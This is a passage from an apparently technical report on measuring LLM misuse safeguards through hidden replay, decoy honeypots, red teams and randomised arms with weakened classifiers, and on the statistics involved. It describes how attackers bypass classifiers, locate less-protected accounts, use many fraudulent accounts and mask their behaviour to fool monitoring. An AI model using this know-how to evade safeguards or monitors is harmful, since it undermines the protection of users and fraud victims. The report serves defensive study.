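
In the running example, a served arm with 1% of accounts receives 10 of the day's 1,000 attack attempts, while hidden replay can cover all 1,000. If the true success rate without the layer is 0.40 and attempts are independent, the standard error of a day's estimate is √(0.40 × 0.60 / n), which is 0.15 for 10 attempts and 0.015 for 1,000. On a typical day, the served arm's estimate could fall anywhere from about 10% to 70%, while the replay estimate would fall between 37% and 43%.

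Replay also produces pairs. The operator sees what happened to each attempt with the layer and what would have happened without it, so it can count the doomed, protected, harmed and immune attempts instead of inferring them from two separate groups. Bans can't make the groups drift apart, because there is only one group. Attackers can't notice the arm and avoid it either. (A model may answer the same request differently each time, so where the operator has to generate a fresh reply, it should generate several and grade them all.)

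Replaying requests mostly takes computing, storage and care. Replaying only requests that already look like attacks costs little, but the operator won't count attacks that nobody recognises. Replaying all traffic could roughly double the cost of serving it. A successful replay also produces the text that the defences exist to prevent, which the operator has to store securely or destroy.

### How well replay has worked

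The closest documented case comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company has started using the method in its pre-release safety review.

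When the real rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction 84% of the time. In the categories where a comparison was possible, it was right 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's existing tests on deliberately difficult prompts. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. That would be poor accuracy for tracking the bypass ratio, since a rise from 0.05 to 0.25 is also a factor of five. A constant error would cancel out when the operator compares one month with the next, but an error that changes with every software update would look like an attack.

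In the worst prediction, replay suggested that one form of cheating would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but it occurred 35.2 times, or about 21 times as often. To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed the released model's own conversations through that same model. The replayed rates should have matched the live ones, so the gap between them measured the difference between the replay environment and the live service. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. An operator testing a missing layer should run the same check by also replaying a sample through the full stack and comparing the results with what happened in production.

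The study shows that replay on this scale is practical. Unlike a relaxed arm, though, it was meant to find out how a new model will treat ordinary users, and it removed no defences, so it gives little evidence of how accurately replay would measure attacks.

Replaying public conversations is less precise. OpenAI measured both its WildChat replays and its production traffic through the full safety stack, and 95% of the predictions fell within a factor of about eleven (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. An operator looking for new attacks should therefore replay its own traffic.

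Privacy rules may limit which traffic an operator can study. For most of their work, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts and traffic from software that calls the model directly. Attackers who automate their work probably use such software, and careful ones can opt out of data sharing. An operator that adopted the same exclusions might miss much of what it wants to measure, so it needs to establish early what abuse monitoring its terms allow.

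### Where replay fails, and whether serving would help

Suppose an attacker asks for a sample bank letter, then for a more urgent version, and intends to ask for a link to a fake login page. In production, the output classifier blocks the urgent version, and the attacker gives up. Replay shows that the blocked version was usable but can't show the request for the link, because the attacker never saw the reply that would have prompted it.

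Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their method approximates a single turn and may miss how users and models adapt to each other. In their early experiments, simulating more turns brought no meaningful improvement. But most of the users they studied presumably had no reason to probe the model, whereas an attacker's next message depends heavily on the result of the last one. Replay will therefore tend to underestimate s_R, the success rate without the layer, for long attacks, which makes the bypass ratio too high. If attackers move from single requests to long conversations, the replayed s_R may even fall while their attacks get stronger.

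The operator can have another model play the attacker and continue from the unblocked reply. This keeps the whole exchange inside the company, but the result depends on how well the model imitates an attacker. A served arm has the advantage of recording what actual attackers do next.

If an agent (a model that acts through tools) sends emails or buys goods, replaying a blocked request would carry out the act that the defence stopped. So the operator has to simulate the tools or give the agent an isolated copy of the system it works on. Williams and colleagues call realistic tool use a central challenge, although they report promising results with simulated tools.

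*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that monitors visitors to a web application. Once a visitor behaves like an attacker, for instance by using a planted fake password, the software sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy. The researchers tested it on 40 vulnerable applications with ARTEX, an automated attack framework that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions. Without the defence, ARTEX compromised the real application in 20 of the 40 tasks. With the defence, it compromised the copy in 14 tasks and the real application in none. The same grading program judged both versions. Diverting ARTEX to the copy let the researchers watch attacks succeed over many steps without any loss to the real application.

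Each task had only one run, and 9 of the 40 defended tasks had no valid run. The targets were also single applications, which are far easier to copy than everything an agent might reach on the open internet. Even so, an agent's outside effects seem a better reason to build copies than to serve real users with weaker defences, because those effects are what make a relaxed arm most dangerous.

Some outcomes appear only later. A fake bank email may fool its victim a week after the model wrote it, and the operator would usually not find out. A card company learns of fraud when a customer disputes a charge, but an AI company gets no such report when somebody types a password into a fake page. Serving the email would therefore allow the harm without producing useful data, except perhaps on a platform where the operator can watch the whole transaction.

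Long conversations with real attackers are therefore the only case here in which the operator clearly learns more by serving traffic with weaker defences. Even then, decoys and hired attackers provide some of the same information.

### Decoy answers

A honeypot is a fake target that attracts attackers so that defenders can study or delay them. The copy in the experiment with ARTEX is a honeypot. Other researchers have put the honeypot in the conversation itself.

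Wu, Wang and Liao (2025), in *Active Honeypot Guardrail System*, trained a small model to add tempting follow-up questions to a chatbot's safe replies. The questions contain nothing usable, but an attacker who answers them reveals their aim. *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses four model-driven agents to stall attackers, mislead them, record their methods and coordinate the response. *HoneyRoute* (Jin, 2026) scores each request in about 38 milliseconds and sends suspicious ones to an imitation of the production model. A judging model found the imitation's answers to harmless requests equivalent to the production model's 92.9% of the time.

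| System | Reported effect on attacks | Reported effect on honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Defence succeeded 98.05% of the time, against 19.96% for GPT-4o alone | Not tested |
| Li and colleagues | Success rates of 5.7–14.0% across four models, against 11.4–26.4% for the best rival defence on each | Average helpfulness scores of 7.06–8.39, but no misrouting rate |
| Jin | Caught 91.8% of malicious requests | Misrouted 30% of harmless security questions, or 3.3% after a correction |
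| Roh and colleagues | Real compromises by ARTEX fell from 20 to 0 of 40 tasks | Never misrouted a simple web crawler in 117 runs |

These figures are too weak to rank the systems. Wu and colleagues describe their paper as a very simple preprint. Li and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which are several generations old. The evidence for Jin's correction comes from only 30 questions, of which the number misrouted fell from nine to one. The web crawler only followed links, and never logged in, searched or uploaded anything as a customer would. Roh and colleagues also didn't compare their copy with blocking the detected visitors, or test against an attacker who changes identity.

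Misrouting matters more here than with an ordinary filter because a person who gets a decoy may act on it, whereas someone who gets a refusal knows it and can rephrase or complain. The misrouted questions in Jin's test were the kind a security engineer asks when protecting a company's website. In another test, Jin sent 300 harmless requests to a version that plants fake credentials when a request looks suspicious, and 116 of them triggered the fake credentials.

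Unlike replay, decoys can show the operator what attackers ask for after an apparent success. They don't yield a bypass ratio, because they only receive attackers whom some detector has already caught. The attackers the operator most wants to know about have learned to pass the detector, so they go straight to production. A fall in the number of attackers reaching the decoys could therefore mean that there are fewer attacks or that more of them are evading the detector.

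Decoys also have to be convincing. ARTEX reported planted secrets as genuine in 30 of 120 defended tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, the other attacker in the same study, never submitted a planted secret in 80 defended runs. The comparison is loose because the two had different instructions and reported their findings differently. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that a capable attacker will stay fooled.

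### Hired attackers and the misuse safety case

A developer can pay a group of people, called a red team, to attack its system, or offer a bounty to anyone who reports a working attack. Either method can test the developer's full defences and a weaker set side by side, with no harm to outsiders if the developer contains the results.

The most complete plan for doing this continuously is a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer. Experts first compile a set of harmful requests. Red-team members then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how long each success takes. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the same model without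 safeguards.

The developer then converts the extra time into risk. Let Q be the number of hazardous requests a day that an amateur would make of an unprotected model, and E(r) the total time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. The chances of success with and without safeguards are linked by

p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q).

In a hypothetical case, an amateur needs 60 answers and requests two a day, which takes 30 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the amateur has the same chance of success on day 70 that they would otherwise have had on day 30. Many people will have given up by then, so the developer combines the formula with an estimate of how long people persist.

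The red team keeps working after launch. It searches the internet for new methods and may buy them on black markets, as real attackers would. If the estimated risk is heading for the developer's limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary, but when they simulated a single trick suddenly defeating every safeguard, risk took three months to cross the limit with their example settings. They say the argument fails when someone can do great harm with a few requests or within a few days, and they leave that problem unsolved.

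This plan provides much of the benefit of a relaxed arm. If the same people attack both stacks every month with the same budget, the developer can interpret changes in the two rates in much the same way. Testers improve with practice, so the developer should bring in new ones regularly. However, the developer can't learn from a red team how many real attackers use a method, or discover methods the team hasn't thought of.

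Red-teaming can also take a lot of work. Anthropic's tests of its newest classifiers took more than 1,700 hours. In tests of the previous generation, red-teamers sent 695,000 queries and found 13 attacks that drew answers to more than five of the eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in enough detail to count as high-risk. At that rate of about one discovery per 53,000 queries, an operator that faced 1,000 attempts a day would wait nearly two months, on average, for a single success in production. A live comparison may therefore record almost no successes against the production defences for the most serious content. Results also depend heavily on who is attacking. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that no bounty participant fully defeated one intermediate system, but experts outside the bounty did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

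### Vetted customers

Some customers have good reasons to want fewer safeguards. A company that tests banks' security may need realistic fraudulent emails, and a virologist may need answers that a filter would block. A developer can therefore sell the same model with two levels of safeguards and reserve the looser version for customers it has checked. Those customers' traffic seems to provide an existing relaxed arm for detecting adaptive attackers.

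However, the two groups of customers aren't comparable. The vetted group contains professionals who write precise requests, have permission for what they do and don't need to disguise it. Vetting exists to keep out the attackers whose adaptation the operator wants to measure. Suppose 60% of flagged requests succeed in the vetted version and 2% in the general one. Dividing 2% by 60% mixes the effect of the missing layer with the differences between the customers. If attackers learned a new trick for the general version, the vetted rate might not change.

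A developer could randomise within the vetted group, for example by switching a classifier on for half of the customers each week. This fair comparison would help the developer find out how much honest work the classifier obstructs, but the developer wouldn't learn anything about attackers from it. The main drawbacks are the checks themselves and the risk that somebody steals a vetted account.

### Limits on serving real users

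Severity is the first consideration, because the damage from one good answer about a pathogen would exceed any acceptable limit on harm. Meta never exempts severe violations from enforcement in its holdout, and an AI operator has at least as much reason to exclude them from the group with weaker defences. The operator also needs a reliable way to exclude them, which it loses if the classifier it removes for the test is the one that recognises dangerous biology.

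Consent is a problem even for smaller harms. Participants in a drug trial agree to the risk and mostly bear it themselves. In an arm with weaker defences, a user who gets the model to write a fraudulent email benefits from it, while the victim has never heard of the experiment. Changing the terms of service can't fix this, because the victim may not be a customer.

The operator may also have promised not to weaken its defences. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues includes the claim that safeguards stay in place for as long as the model is deployed, because nobody outside the developer seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. A relaxed arm defeats this argument because the developer itself weakens the safeguards. Developers' own safety frameworks make related commitments. In its April 2025 version, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards that sufficiently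 reduce the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with "High" capability. It would be hard to argue that having those safeguards on 99 accounts satisfies the requirement for a hundredth account without them. Companies revise these frameworks often, so an operator should check the version in force when the arm would start.

The law can make such a promise binding. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about that risk. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows 72 hours for reporting. Neither law appears to address randomised removal of defences. But if a developer's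 framework says that a classifier protects every user, running the weaker-defence arm would break the developer's own published rules, and the developer might also have misled the public.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and its safety chapter covers only the most capable models. Developers that sign it agree to assess serious risks, to go ahead only if they judge those risks acceptable, and to report serious incidents. They also agree to give independent evaluators access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. This lets outside experts study a model with weaker defences without serving it to unsuspecting members of the public.

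### The case for a small harm, and the case against

The best argument for serving is that it could prevent far more successful attacks than it adds. In the running example, the relaxed arm lets about 3.8 extra attacks succeed each day, because 10 attempts succeed 40% of the time instead of 2%. If attackers learn to pass the output classifier and production's rate rises from 2% to 10%, about 80 extra attacks succeed each day. For each day sooner that the arm leads to a repair, it would prevent about as many successful attacks as it adds in three weeks. The operator already tolerates 20 successes a day in production, so refusing to add about four to prevent 80 may seem squeamish.

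However, the calculation compares the arm with doing nothing, and the operator has better alternatives. Production traffic alone would show the jump, and grading the blocked replies would show, with far more data, that the output classifier was the layer that failed. The arm should be judged by how many days it saves over those methods, which is probably none for attacks that take a single request.

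The arithmetic also treats all successful attacks as equal, but one very harmful success could outweigh all the harm the arm prevents. It assumes, too, that the arm stays small. If attackers find the less protected accounts, they will share them, and the extra harm will grow beyond what the operator planned. The people harmed are also different from the people protected. Many people accept that a company will sometimes fail to stop a crime, but would object if it had deliberately made the crime easier. The public may learn of the experiment through a leak, as with Facebook's 2019 test, and the operator should expect to have to defend it.

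Both sides could agree that the harm is worth accepting if it is minor and there is no other way to get the information. They will probably disagree about how often both conditions hold. Such cases should be rare, because replay can provide much of the same information.

### A decision rule

An operator can work through the following steps and stop as soon as it has its answer.

1. Name the decision that the measurement would change, such as whether to retrain the output classifier. If no result would change it, don't measure.
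2. If the layer judges finished replies, grade the ones it blocks.
3. If the layer acts earlier, use hidden replay, and replay a sample through the full stack to measure the error.
4. If the attacks take many turns or use tools, pay people to attack both stacks, with an isolated copy of anything the model can affect.
5. Serve randomly chosen users only if a specific question is still open and the worst credible result is minor and reversible. The operator must also be able to compensate anyone harmed, its published commitments must allow the arm, and its staff must be able to switch it off within hours.

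For weapons, serious cyberattacks, child abuse or anything else that could kill or permanently injure someone, the operator should stop at step 4, even if it still has unanswered questions. Spam and fake product reviews might qualify for step 5. The bank email probably wouldn't, because the operator couldn't find and repay the people who lost money.

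## Building the relaxed arm and assigning traffic to it

Suppose an operator that wants to prevent fake product reviews has reached the last step of the decision rule. Its output classifier blocks replies that look like such reviews. The operator wants to know what persistent attackers do over a long conversation when nothing blocks those replies, so it has decided to give 1% of accounts the weaker service. We keep the earlier invented figures of 1,000 attack attempts a day, of which 40% succeed without the classifier and 2% with it.

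### Choosing the layer

The relaxed arm should omit only one layer of defence. If the operator removes both the input and output classifiers and the bypass ratio later rises, attackers may have learned to pass either one, and the operator can't tell which from the data. Other experiments on the same accounts cause a similar problem. Google strongly advises its engineers to run one canary at a time, partly because overlapping canaries contaminate each other's signals.

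The operator also has to be able to remove the layer for some accounts and not others, which is possible with an output classifier but not with refusal training.

Testing one layer measures what it adds to the others, which may be far less than it would do alone. Suppose 40% of attempts succeed with no classifiers, 4% with either of two similar classifiers alone, and 3% with both. Removing either one raises the rate from 3% to 4%, so each has a bypass ratio of 0.75 and looks nearly useless. An operator who removed both for that reason would see 40% of attempts succeed.

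### Keeping everything else equal

The safest way to relax the classifier is to keep it running and ignore its flags for one kind of harm. In the relaxed arm, it still checks every reply before the system releases it, so both arms respond equally fast. If the classifier flags a fake review, the system records the flag and releases the reply. If it flags anything else, the system blocks the reply. This keeps the strictest harm categories fully protected, but it is only safe if the classifier reports what kind of harm it found, not just "harmful" or "harmless".

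The recorded flags also show which successful attacks in the relaxed arm the classifier would have stopped. They can count towards account bans too, so that the same requests close an account in either arm and clumsy attackers don't accumulate in the relaxed one. The arms still won't match exactly, because an attacker in production sees the blocks and may slow down before the ban.

The relaxed arm keeps refusal training, the input classifier and logging. Both arms have to use the same model version and hidden instructions, and get any update at the same time.

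### A comparison group of the same size and age

Release engineers often compare a canary with a small copy of the old system instead of all of production. Sanden (2015) showed a Netflix setup in which 88 servers keep the old version, 6 get the new one, and another 6 run the old version as a control. Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta*, about a tool that Google and Netflix built for analysing canaries, likewise compares the canary with a newly deployed copy of production. According to Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, the copy should match the canary in start time, size, and type and amount of traffic. Otherwise a difference between the two may come from a cache that hasn't filled yet, for example, rather than from the new version.

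When traffic is assigned by account, the account's age probably matters more than caches do. Attackers who lose an account tend to open another, so many returning attackers have new accounts, and those who still have old ones were careful enough to avoid a ban. The operator should therefore draw the relaxed arm and a comparison group from the same list of accounts on the same day, and give each later account the same chance of joining either group.

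A comparison group with 1% of accounts receives about 10 attempts a day and records one success every five days. That is far too little data to measure a 2% success rate, so the operator still needs the rest of production to do so. The operator uses the comparison group to find faults in the experiment itself. If its accounts wait longer for replies or get more refusals than the rest of production, the experimental setup is affecting them, and presumably the relaxed arm too.

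The operator can look for such faults before weakening anything. Google Cloud's *Canary analysis* recommends an A-A test, in which both groups run the same version, and says that the analysis should always pass it. (That is slightly too strict, since a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate will fail one such run in twenty.)

*Do Price Ranges Increase Click-throughs?* (2016) shows what an A-A test can find. The researchers noticed that many visitors to a listings website had been in both groups. A programming error was making cookies expire, so the site reassigned visitors every 90 hours, though the researchers had first suspected people who clear their cookies. Visitors whose group changed made up 22% of traffic. The researchers thought this did little harm, because the change they were testing should affect only behaviour on the current page.

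An operator couldn't be reassured in the same way, because an attacker remembers what worked. The error would also bring more accounts into the experiment. If the operator redrew a 1% arm every 90 hours, nearly 8% of accounts would spend some time in it within a month.

### The automatic shut-off

Spinnaker, which automates software releases, lets engineers mark a measure as critical. If that measure goes wrong, the whole canary fails immediately, however well everything else is doing. A relaxed arm needs several such measures. The system should return every account to the full stack if any of these things happens:

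- A successful attack turns up in a harm category that the test excludes.
- Successes in the arm pass a limit set in advance, such as 60 in a week when the operator expected 28.
- The arm receives far more than its share of attack attempts, such as 50 in a day instead of 10.
- Logging, grading or the silent classifier stops working.
- The planned end date arrives.

The shut-off has to check its measures often, and each measure should cover a short period. Google describes a 30-minute canary that fails because its measure covers the past hour and so includes errors from before the canary began. A long window can also delay a shut-off. If the system checks only daily totals, an attacker who finds the relaxed arm in the evening may be able to use it until morning.

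Google Cloud suggests testing a canary analysis on a version known to be bad. Similarly, the operator can have staff send known attacks from test accounts in the relaxed arm to see whether the arm shuts down.

### Requests, sessions, accounts or linked groups

The operator next has to decide whether to assign traffic at random by request, by session (one conversation), by account, or by group of accounts that seem to belong to the same person or organisation.

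If the relaxed arm receives a share f of traffic and an attacker gets k independent draws, the chance that at least one draw lands in the arm is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. The table applies this formula to an attacker with 100 accounts who holds two conversations from each account and sends five requests in each conversation.

| Unit of assignment | Draws | Chance of reaching a 1% arm | Chance of reaching a 5% arm |
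|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Session | 200 | 87% | over 99.9% |
| Account | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Linked group, if the operator finds every link | 1 | 1% | 5% |

Assigning each request separately gives the operator the most units to compare, but it lets one attacker see both arms within minutes. It also splits conversations between the arms. For example, the relaxed arm may write a fake review for an attacker, and production may then block the attacker's request to make the review angrier. That conversation belongs to neither arm, although the operator set up the relaxed arm to observe long conversations.

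Assigning traffic by session keeps each conversation in one arm, but an attacker can be reassigned at random by starting a new chat. Creating a new account is usually harder because it may require a phone number or a payment card, so the account is probably the smallest unit worth considering.

Linked groups give the best protection but the fewest units. If 50 groups send all of the day's attempts, a 1% arm has a 61% chance of containing none of them. If a single group that sends half the attempts landed in the arm, it would add about 500 attempts a day, and the operator would mostly be measuring one attacker.

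### When one arm affects the other

Comparing two arms assumes that what happens in one doesn't affect the other. Statisticians call a breach of this assumption interference. Google gives a software example in which a canary's response to a client's first request changes the client's second request, which goes to the control.

Advertising researchers have a related problem, because one shopper may look like several. *The Identity Fragmentation Bias* (2020) gives the example of somebody who sees an advert on a desktop computer and buys the product on a phone. If a company randomises by device or browser, this person can land in both groups. *Counterfactual-based Incrementality Measurement in a Digital Ad-Buying Platform* (2017) argues that this should make the advert look less effective than it is. Statistical corrections exist, such as the one Coey and Bailey proposed in 2016 for experiments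 that randomise by cookie. However, attackers may open extra accounts to try to get into a different group, which shoppers don't do.

With attackers, the direction of the error is harder to predict. Take the earlier case in which 100 of the 1,000 daily attempts come from people with a trick for passing the classifier, who succeed 11% of the time in production, against 1% for everyone else. Now suppose the people with the trick find some relaxed accounts and send everything through them:

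| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in the relaxed arm per day | 10 | 109 |
| Success rate in the relaxed arm | 40% | 40% |
| Success rate in production | 2% | 1% |
| Bypass ratio | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Successes per day in both arms | about 24 | about 53 |

The classifier now looks twice as good, although the number of successful attacks has more than doubled. This problem is visible only in the counts, so the shut-off should track the number of attempts as well as their success rate.

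### Attackers who simply try again

Some attackers have far more than 100 accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. If Anthropic had assigned 1% of accounts to a relaxed arm, that network would have had about 200 accounts in it. These companies wanted large amounts of ordinary output and weren't necessarily trying to get past a harm classifier, but people who want fake reviews in bulk could presumably buy access in the same way.

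Security software faced this difficulty before chatbots did. It recognises known attacks by patterns called signatures. Old signatures pile up, slow the software down and cause false alarms, but people are reluctant to delete them. When an attack disappears, the attackers may have lost interest, or the signature may be deterring them. As a compromise, Katz and Livshits (2018), in *Security*, proposed checking a smaller sample of traffic for each attack as it becomes rarer.

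They tested the idea on simulated attacks, based on nearly nine years of updates to the signatures for Snort, a program that detects network intrusions. The simulation chose new sampling rates every three days. When some attacks matched several signatures, sampling removed about 20% of the false alarms and missed about 12% of the real attacks that Snort would otherwise have caught.

Katz and Livshits acknowledged that an attacker could repeat an attack until the software failed to check one instance. They expected the danger to pass quickly, because repeated attacks would show up in the data and raise the sampling rate again. Their simulation gives little support for this, since the number of simulated attacks fell along a preset curve and no attacker reacted to the sampling.

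Their remedy also works poorly for a relaxed arm, because checking more traffic during an attack shrinks the arm just when the operator most wants its data. The operator could correct for the changing share by weighting each attempt, as Stripe does with released payments, but a very small arm would still contain almost no attempts to weight. Another of their suggestions, that software check more often for the most damaging attacks, is easy to apply here. A relaxed arm should check all traffic for the strictest harm categories.

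### Countermeasures and their costs

Assigning linked accounts to the same arm addresses the problem most directly. If the operator can sort the attacker's 100 accounts into five groups, the chance that any of them reaches a 1% arm falls from 63% to about 5%. Anthropic traced accounts through network addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It also found that one company used several types of account, which hid the coordination, and that the reselling network mixed in requests from unrelated customers. An operator that links accounts by network address alone would therefore miss some attackers and group some honest customers with unrelated accounts.

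Linking accounts can bias the comparison as well as shrink it. If staff investigate accounts after a run of blocked replies, they will find more links among production accounts, where the blocks happen, and remove more organised attackers from that arm. The operator should use only links it could have found before assignment, such as a shared payment card. If it later discovers that one attacker has accounts in both arms, it should move that attacker's relaxed-arm accounts to production and report the results with and without the attacker.

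Keeping the assignment secret affects the measurement very little. The system can combine each group's identifier with a secret key to produce a number that looks random, then put the groups with the lowest 1% of numbers in the relaxed arm. Each group's assignment then stays the same and outsiders can't predict it, though they can still discover it by using their accounts and comparing results.

Changing the key occasionally makes a discovered account lose its value, but it exposes more accounts to the weaker defences. With a new draw every week, about 41% of all accounts would spend at least a week in a 1% arm within a year, and the attacker with 100 accounts would have a 98% chance of reaching it within four weeks. Attackers would also carry what they learned there back into production, so the two arms would become less distinct with every rotation.

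If the output classifier has its own refusal message, an account that never sees that message is probably in the relaxed arm. The operator can remove this clue by giving every layer's refusals the same wording and delay, and can record in its logs which layer acted. Honest users then get a less helpful explanation, and everyone may wait as long as the slowest layer takes. Even identical refusals can't hide the attacker's success rate, which is twenty times as high in the relaxed arm.

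Short runs limit the damage once somebody notices the weaker defences. A two-week run would collect about 140 attempts, of which 56 would succeed. Four runs a year would leave 44 weeks without a relaxed arm, so a shift could go undetected for almost three months. Two weeks may also be long enough for an organised attacker to exploit the relaxed arm. When Anthropic released a new model, one of the companies it accuses redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

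The best evidence for limiting repeated attempts comes from the password game that Pfister and colleagues studied. Players rarely beat strong defences right away. With GPT-4 in the game's general version, successful players needed 1.4 prompts on average when there were no defences and 86.6 when all the defences worked together. Many of the failed prompts triggered a defence. Pfister and colleagues took sessions whose winning prompt had got past every defence, and calculated that ending each session after three flagged prompts would have stopped 75% of them.

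The players didn't know about any such limit, so they had no reason to be careful, and real attackers might do better. The limit would also catch some honest users. The combined defence with GPT-4 wrongly flagged 1.9% of ordinary prompts and 26.3% of harmless prompts that the researchers had written to look suspicious. If each prompt of a given kind has the same independent chance of being flagged, someone who sends ten ordinary prompts has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching three flags, compared with 51% for someone who sends ten suspicious-looking ones.

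If the relaxed arm limits each account to three flags, an attacker with 100 accounts can still make 300 flagged attempts, so the limit also has to cover groups of linked accounts. A limit of three also cuts off the long conversations that the arm is meant to record. A higher limit, perhaps ten, might be a reasonable compromise for fake reviews, but it would let a persistent attacker get more of those reviews.

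Linked assignment, secrecy and identical refusals seem worth having in any relaxed arm. Rotation is harder to justify because it gives attackers more chances to find the arm and leaves the operator with less stable groups. A single short run with freshly drawn groups is simpler.

### Practising in one arm, behaving well in the other

An attacker who finds a relaxed account can use it for practice. Without the output classifier, the attacker can learn which requests the other layers let through, and then concentrate on beating the classifier in production. Success rates may then rise in both arms, and the operator would correctly conclude that attacks had grown stronger without realising that the experiment had contributed to this.

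Random assignment lets the operator check whether attackers are learning from the relaxed arm. Among attackers with 69 linked accounts each, about half will have at least one account in a 1% arm by chance. If that half's production accounts start to succeed more often than the other half's, those attackers are probably learning from the arm. This works only if the operator knows of many large groups of linked accounts. A simpler precaution is to analyse only each group's first conversation after assignment, as Pfister and colleagues did when they studied blocking using only a player's first session at a given level. This keeps most of the attackers' practice out of the data, but it also discards most of what persistent attackers do.

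An attacker might instead behave well in the relaxed arm, keeping the arm's success rate at 40%, while sending stronger attacks to production. The operator would then lose the early warning that a rise in that rate normally gives. This takes little effort because the arm receives only about ten attempts a day, and a few accounts can supply most of them.

The operator can replay production's attack attempts against the weaker stack, without showing users the replies, to detect whether the relaxed arm's attackers are unrepresentative, at least for attacks that take a single reply. They are if 70% of the replayed attempts succeed but only 40% of attempts in the relaxed arm do. This check doesn't work for long conversations. For those, the operator could ask hired testers to try production's attacks on the weaker stack, but they can only repeat attacks that somebody has noticed.

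## Choosing the share of traffic

The operator worried about fake reviews has so far put 1% of accounts in the relaxed arm without a reason for that figure. It should first write down the smallest change it needs to detect, how long it can wait, and how many extra successful attacks it is willing to cause. It can then look for the smallest share that lets it detect the change in time without exceeding the harm limit. If there is no such share, the operator shouldn't run the relaxed arm, because any share within the limit would expose people to harm and still be too small to detect the change in time.

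Published advice on release canaries helps only a little. Google tells its engineers that basic checks don't need a very large canary, and that a service with varied requests needs more canary traffic than one with uniform requests. It also suggests basing the size on past canary failures rather than the worst imaginable case, which is poor advice when the failures are harmful answers. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) explains that LinkedIn releases new features to 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users. LinkedIn has millions of daily visitors, whereas the operator here receives ten attack attempts a day in a 1% arm.

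### How far the bypass ratio moves by chance

Suppose production's success rate doubles from 2% to 4% between one fortnight and the next, while the relaxed rate stays at 40%. The bypass ratio b then doubles from 0.05 to 0.10. The operator can trust this change only if it is much larger than the usual random variation in b, which is approximately

variance of ln b ≈ (1 − s_R)/(n_R s_R) + (1 − s_P)/(n_P s_P),

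where n_R and n_P are the numbers of attempts in the relaxed and production arms. The formula uses the natural logarithm, ln b, because the logarithm of a ratio tends to follow the normal distribution more closely than the ratio itself. It is a rearrangement of a standard result for comparing two risks. Deeks and Higgins (2010), in *Statistical algorithms in Review Manager 5*, give the variance as one divided by the number of events in each group, minus one divided by the size of each group.

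The first term comes from the relaxed arm and the second from production. Since n times s is the number of successes, each term is close to one divided by that number when successes are rare. A 1% arm receives 140 attempts in a fortnight, of which 56 succeed, so its term is 0.6/56, or 0.0107. Production receives 13,860 attempts, of which about 277 succeed, so its term is 0.98/277, or 0.0035. This is about a third of the relaxed arm's term, because production has only about five times as many successes despite having 99 times as many attempts.

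To compare two fortnights, the operator adds their variances. In the second fortnight, production's term falls to 0.0017 because production has twice as many successes. The four terms add up to 0.0267, so the standard error of the change is √0.0267, or 0.163. Doubling b raises ln b by 0.693, or about 4.2 standard errors.

As a rough guide, an operator that treats any difference beyond 1.96 standard errors as a real change will raise a false alarm in 5% of comparisons where nothing has changed. A real change must be about 2.8 standard errors for the operator to detect it four times out of five. By that standard, an arm with 1% of traffic looks more than adequate.

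The operator has to test whether the ratio changed between fortnights. Checking whether each fortnight's ratio is statistically significant isn't enough, as Altman and Bland (2003) show in *Interaction revisited* with an example from trials of hormone replacement therapy. The therapy appeared to cut fractures by 33% in younger women, which was significant, and by 12% in older women, which wasn't. But the difference between the two results was only 1.24 standard errors, so the trials gave no good evidence that the therapy's effect depended on age.

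### When one attacker makes many attempts

The figure of 4.2 assumes that attempts are independent. In practice, an attacker with a good trick will reuse it and keep succeeding, while another will keep failing in the same way. Twenty attempts by one person therefore provide less information about attackers in general than one attempt by each of twenty people.

Medical researchers have this problem when they assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. They measure the similarity within a group by the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, which *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients* defines as the variance between groups divided by the total variance. It is 0 if patients at the same clinic are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they all have the same outcome. With m people in each group, the variance of an estimate grows by a factor called the design effect:

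design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

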